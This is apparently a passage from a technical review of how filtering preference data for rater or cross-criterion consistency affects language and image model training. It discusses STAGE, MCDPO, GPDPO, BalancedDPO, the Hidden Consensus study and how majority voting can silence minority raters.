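Filtering comparisons for rater agreement or for consistency among criteria gives a developer cleaner labels but less data. The loss can be severe when there are many criteria. *STAGE* trained language models on 15 criteria, including accuracy, candour and creativity. Its researchers sampled 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and another language model scored them on all 15 criteria. When they kept only pairs in which the preferred response scored at least as high as the other on every criterion, fewer than 2,000 training samples remained.

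### Why the loss grows with the number of criteria

A pair that fails on one criterion still fails if the developer adds another, so extra criteria can only shrink the data. How fast it shrinks depends on how closely the criteria are related. If they are unrelated and never tie, each new criterion halves the number of consistent pairs. If the reward gaps on the criteria are jointly normal, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two, the share of consistent pairs is 2/(K + 1) for K criteria, which falls much more slowly.

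| Number of criteria | Consistent pairs if criteria are unrelated | Consistent pairs at a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% |
| 15 | 0.006% | 12.5% |

Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, so *STAGE* had 2.4 million possible comparisons. We would expect about 146 of these to be consistent if the 15 criteria were unrelated, and 300,000 at a correlation of 0.5. The actual total falls between the two, but it doesn't show the effect of the filter alone. *STAGE* attributes the shortage partly to sampling constraints, which it doesn't describe. Its filter also allowed ties, which are common on a five-point scale and should have let more pairs through. *STAGE* never varied the number of criteria, so the link between that number and the loss of comparisons comes from arithmetic rather than from its experiment.

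Some of the loss was probably avoidable. When choosing prompts, the researchers had a model mark which criteria each prompt could test, since a maths question, for example, is a poor test of ethical compliance. But the strict filter required the preferred response to match or beat the other on all 15 criteria, so one careless score on an irrelevant criterion could eliminate a useful pair. A developer could avoid this by filtering each pair only on the criteria its prompt can test.

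*STAGE* doesn't show how well a model trained on the surviving pairs would perform. Its comparison with Reward Consistency Sampling instead used 20,000 new pairs, in which a large model's response was always preferred to a small model's. The result is therefore weak evidence about strict filtering.

### What a model can learn from conflicting pairs

The missing pairs also differ from the remaining ones in what a model can learn from them. If a developer labels the refusal as the winner in the serial-killer pair, a model trained on that label learns to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness for that request. A consistency filter removes this pair but might keep a pair of refusals in which one is more useful and no more harmful. A model trained on such pairs could learn to write better refusals without learning when to refuse.

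Whether conflicting pairs are useful also depends on the training method. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this on image generation in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*. They used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between two images made from the same text, and scored the images with four models: an aesthetic predictor, CLIP (which measures how well an image matches the text), and HPS and PickScore (which predict people's preferences). Together with the human choice, this gave five criteria.

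Their method, MCDPO, tells the image model which criteria each image won. For a pair with images y_w and y_l, a list γ contains 1 for each criterion that y_w wins, −1 for each that it loses and 0 for each tie. The loss is

−log σ(s(y_w, γ) − s(y_l, γ)) − log σ(s(y_l, −γ) − s(y_w, −γ))

Here s(y, γ) is DPO's usual score, except that the model being trained also takes γ as input. Suppose y_w is prettier but matches the text less well. The first term trains the model to prefer y_w when the instruction is "win on aesthetics, lose on text match". The second trains it to prefer y_l when the instruction is the opposite. Ordinary DPO would only train the model to prefer y_w, including its poorer match to the text. After training, a user can instruct the MCDPO model to win on every criterion.

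Jang and colleagues compared several ways of training Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model, each using 18% of the Pick-a-Pic data. The table shows how often each trained model beat the original, averaged over six automatic measures. Four of these measures are the models that labelled the data, so the last column averages only the other two, ImageReward and MPS.

| Method | Training pairs | All six measures | Two measures not used in training |
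|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | Random | 66.7% | 65.4% |
| Ordinary DPO | Conflicting only | 59.0% | 59.3% |
| Ordinary DPO | Non-conflicting only | 78.7% | 77.9% |
| MCDPO | Random | 81.1% | 79.8% |
| MCDPO | Conflicting only | 77.0% | 74.2% |

Conflicting pairs contain something a model can learn, since MCDPO did far better on them than ordinary DPO, and also beat ordinary DPO on random pairs. But the table also supports filtering out conflicts, which raised ordinary DPO's win rate by 12 points. The filtered model beat MCDPO trained only on conflicts. MCDPO trained on random pairs beat the filtered model by only 2.4 points, and did worse on CLIP (57.6% against 62.8%).

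The filter discarded 82% of the dataset, but the comparison doesn't show the effect of losing that data because every method used the same number of pairs. The loss would matter to a developer who had little data to begin with. Besides handling conflicts differently from ordinary DPO, MCDPO has an extra training stage, uses extra labels, and steers images toward the "win" instruction and away from the "lose" instruction as it generates them. Training on the same labels without any DPO stage reached 73.2%, so conflicting pairs can't explain MCDPO's whole lead over ordinary DPO.

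### How far the image results apply to text

Conflicts seem to harm ordinary DPO on text as well as on images. When Xu, Tong and colleagues trained a harmless language model for helpfulness on inconsistent pairs alone, its harmless rate fell by more than half. DPO uses the same basic loss for text and images, and a developer could put MCDPO's instructions in a language model's prompt, though Jang and colleagues didn't test this.

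The larger doubt is whether a model can always win on every criterion at once. In the Pick-a-Pic data, aesthetic scores had almost no correlation with people's choices (0.01) or with CLIP scores (−0.07). An image can be both attractive and faithful to the text, so the model can combine qualities that it learned from different pairs. The version trained only on conflicts did well when asked to win on every criterion, although it had never seen that instruction in training. Criteria for text can also be compatible, as when someone wants an accurate and polite answer. But under the *Safe RLHF* definitions, no answer to the serial-killer request can be both the most helpful and the most harmless. For such a request, MCDPO would preserve both judgments and let the developer choose between them later.

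### Finding consistent pairs among discarded responses

Some filters discard more than necessary. *GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a filter that works on single responses during reinforcement learning. The model writes four responses to a prompt, and the filter drops any response that scores above the group's average on one criterion and below it on another.

Suppose responses A, B, C and D score 3, 2, 0 and −1 on correctness and 0.4, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9 on length. The averages are 1 and 0.6, so each response is above average on one criterion and below average on the other. The filter drops all four, even though A beats B on both criteria. GPDPO recovers this comparison by looking for pairs that include a dropped response and in which one response is at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. A DPO-style loss with a weight of 0.1 then raises the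 probability of the better response relative to the worse one. This loss directly changes only the dropped responses' probabilities and treats the others' as fixed.

The task was to call software tools correctly, and the length criterion rewarded longer reasoning, up to 512 words. With two criteria, the filter dropped about 9% of the responses sampled during training, and 88% of those dropped were in at least one consistent pair. In a separate run with output format as a third criterion, it dropped about 14%, and 87% of those were in at least one consistent pair. About a quarter of the dropped responses contained exactly the right tool calls.

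Whether the filter drops a response also depends on the other responses in its group. When the researchers expanded groups from four responses to 64, the decision changed for 16% of the original responses when there were two criteria and 27% when there were three, even though their scores stayed the same.

GPDPO improved accuracy over the filter alone in all four tests, which combined two model sizes with two or three criteria. The gains ranged from 0.84 to 2.51 percentage points, or 5 to 15 more correct answers on the 597-question benchmark. Each result comes from a single training run, and the smaller gains could be due to chance.

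Most of the recovered pairs also contained limited information. In a two-criterion run with the original filter, 88% of the pairs that GPDPO would recover were tied on one criterion. In 56%, the responses were equally correct and the winner merely had longer reasoning. Pairs with a tie still seemed to help, since accuracy fell from 64.99% to 63.48% when Xu, Chen and colleagues required a win on both criteria. Ranking responses by total score, which lets a gain on one criterion offset a loss on the other, gave 61.81% accuracy, slightly below the 62.48% from the filter alone.

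GPDPO therefore corrects a fault in filters that judge one response at a time. A filter that compares pairs directly, as Reward Consistency Sampling does, would have kept the pair of A and B. Neither method learns from a pair in which each response wins on a different criterion.

### Letting the criteria vote

A developer can keep conflicting pairs by taking a majority vote across criteria. *BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) did this for images, using HPS, CLIP, PickScore and an aesthetic score. The image that wins on most criteria is labelled as preferred, and the model is then trained on these labels with DPO. Each criterion counts equally, so differences in scale don't give one more influence than the rest.

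BalancedDPO also replaces the reference model with the current version of the model every 100 training steps. The next table separates the two changes, again using win rates against the original Stable Diffusion 1.5. The first row is DPO trained on people's choices.

| Majority vote? | Reference model updated? | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 70.7% | 57.2% | 56.2% | 52.9% |
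| Yes | No | 63.0% | 60.9% | 47.1% | 53.9% |
| No | Yes | 82.5% | 62.3% | 46.1% | 43.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 85.2% | 78.5% | 64.3% | 69.4% |

The full method won on every measure, but the vote alone did worse than ordinary DPO on HPS and PickScore, and its average was lower (56.2% compared with 59.3%). The improvement seems to depend on combining the vote with an updated reference model. As with MCDPO, the scoring models also labelled the training data, so these results may overstate how much people would prefer the new images.

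With four criteria voting, some pairs end in a 2–2 tie. If the criteria were unrelated, this would happen for 37.5% of pairs. The formula gives a tied pair a label of zero, so the pair has no effect on training. The vote also doesn't account for how strongly each criterion favours an image, and three related criteria can outvote the only one that measures something different. In Jang and colleagues' data, HPS, CLIP and PickScore had correlations of 0.42 to 0.47 with one another but almost none with the aesthetic score.

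Tamboli and colleagues suggest using the same approach to balance helpfulness and safety in language models. With only those two criteria, every conflicting pair is a 1–1 tie, so the vote keeps exactly the pairs that a consistency filter would. Adding clarity and completeness could break the tie in the serial-killer pair, but probably in favour of the harmful answer. The method allows weighted votes, so a developer could prevent this by giving harmlessness more weight than the other criteria combined, but the developer would then be setting a priority instead of finding a consensus.

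### When raters accept more than one response

A single winner can also hide that people would accept either response. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in Malaysia in *Hidden Consensus*. They give the example of a question about when the country became independent, which can be answered with 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

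The researchers recruited 20 people from several ethnic groups and age bands. They based their prompts on Malaysian online discussions of topics on which people from different backgrounds might disagree. Three language models each answered every prompt. Three participants then marked each answer acceptable or not and briefly explained why. They could accept all three answers or none, which a forced choice between two responses wouldn't allow.

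Two or more answers had majority support (acceptance by at least two of the three participants) on 85 of 107 prompts (79%). Only one answer had majority support on another 21 prompts, and none did on the remaining prompt. Keeping only the most widely accepted answer would have discarded at least one other majority-supported answer on each of those 85 prompts. The answers in position C won only 14 prompts but had majority support on 73, and 80% of their acceptances came on prompts they didn't win.

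These figures show that a single winner loses information, but they are weaker evidence that the answers reflect distinct points of view. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they rated. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported answers, almost exactly the observed figure. The number of wins may also depend on how the researchers broke ties. Answers in position A won 57 prompts and those in B won 36, although B received more acceptances overall (220 against 212). If acceptances were random and ties went to the earlier letter, A would win about 56 prompts and B about 31.

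The written explanations are better evidence of real differences, since Chua and colleagues found that some gave coherent local, practical or cultural reasons for the discarded answers. But the researchers didn't train a model, so their study can't show how much losing those answers would matter. A person may also accept two answers and still clearly prefer one, so an acceptable answer isn't necessarily as good as the winner.

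Dropping a disputed comparison can harm training less than keeping it with a majority label. If raters find both responses acceptable but split 2–1 when forced to choose, DPO on the majority label lowers the probability of one acceptable response relative to the other. Dropping the pair avoids this, but the model still doesn't learn that both were acceptable.

### Whose judgments disappear

Filtering by agreement affects people with less common views most. Suppose one in five possible raters considers a type of joke harmful. With three randomly chosen raters per joke, keeping only unanimous votes cuts the minority view's share of the labels from 10.4% under majority vote to 1.5%. The arithmetic is the same for raters who are each wrong 20% of the time, so a filter that removes errors well will remove unusual opinions just as well.

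There is some evidence that this affects judgments of harm. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modelled how different demographic groups judge safety and compared these models with one of the majority vote. For most groups, it found rules that identified content the group considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe. The rules accounted for a sizable share of these disagreements, especially for minority groups. This suggests that some of the disagreements are systematic, since random mistakes would be hard to describe with a rule. But any group will disagree with the majority about some content, so the useful comparison is with random groups of the same size.

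*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts in HateXplain, a dataset with three raters per post. Its results suggest that models trained on majority labels are overconfident about the posts where raters disagree. The paper hypothesizes that reward models may have the same problem. It also acknowledges that a 2–1 vote could mean that the dissenting rater has a different threshold for hate or misread the post.

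*The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues more broadly that using measures such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha encourages developers to remove raters who disagree. Its claim that high agreement requires this is too strong, because clearer instructions can also raise agreement. But developers who are judged on kappa do have an incentive to discard answers instead, because this is easier and can raise kappa a lot, as it did for *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

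Outsiders often can't check whose ratings were outvoted. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, reported no demographic information about their raters. Simple majority voting was a common way to choose a label, used in 48 datasets. The survey explains that a single label is reasonable when a developer wants raters to apply a written rule, since departing from the rule is then an error, but that such departures are part of the result when the aim is to record what different people find hateful.

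Some disagreement is plainly error. A careless rater adds noise to every criterion, and a developer who can identify one, for example by repeating items, has good reason to remove those ratings. But removing errors can shift the labels in one direction. In the study by Ghafouri and colleagues, less consistent raters tended to give lower harm scores (r = −0.65), so removing them made the remaining labels stricter. Outvoting a lone rater who sees harm makes the labels more lenient. A developer who applies either filter should compare the average harm rating before and after filtering, because the filter may have changed the safety standard as well as the amount of noise.

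Counting every warning produces more false alarms as raters are added. If each rater independently flags 5% of safe responses by mistake, 14% of safe responses will get at least one flag when there are three raters, and 40% will when there are ten. A developer worried about missing harm could instead send responses with a single flag to more raters, and record who raised the flag and why.
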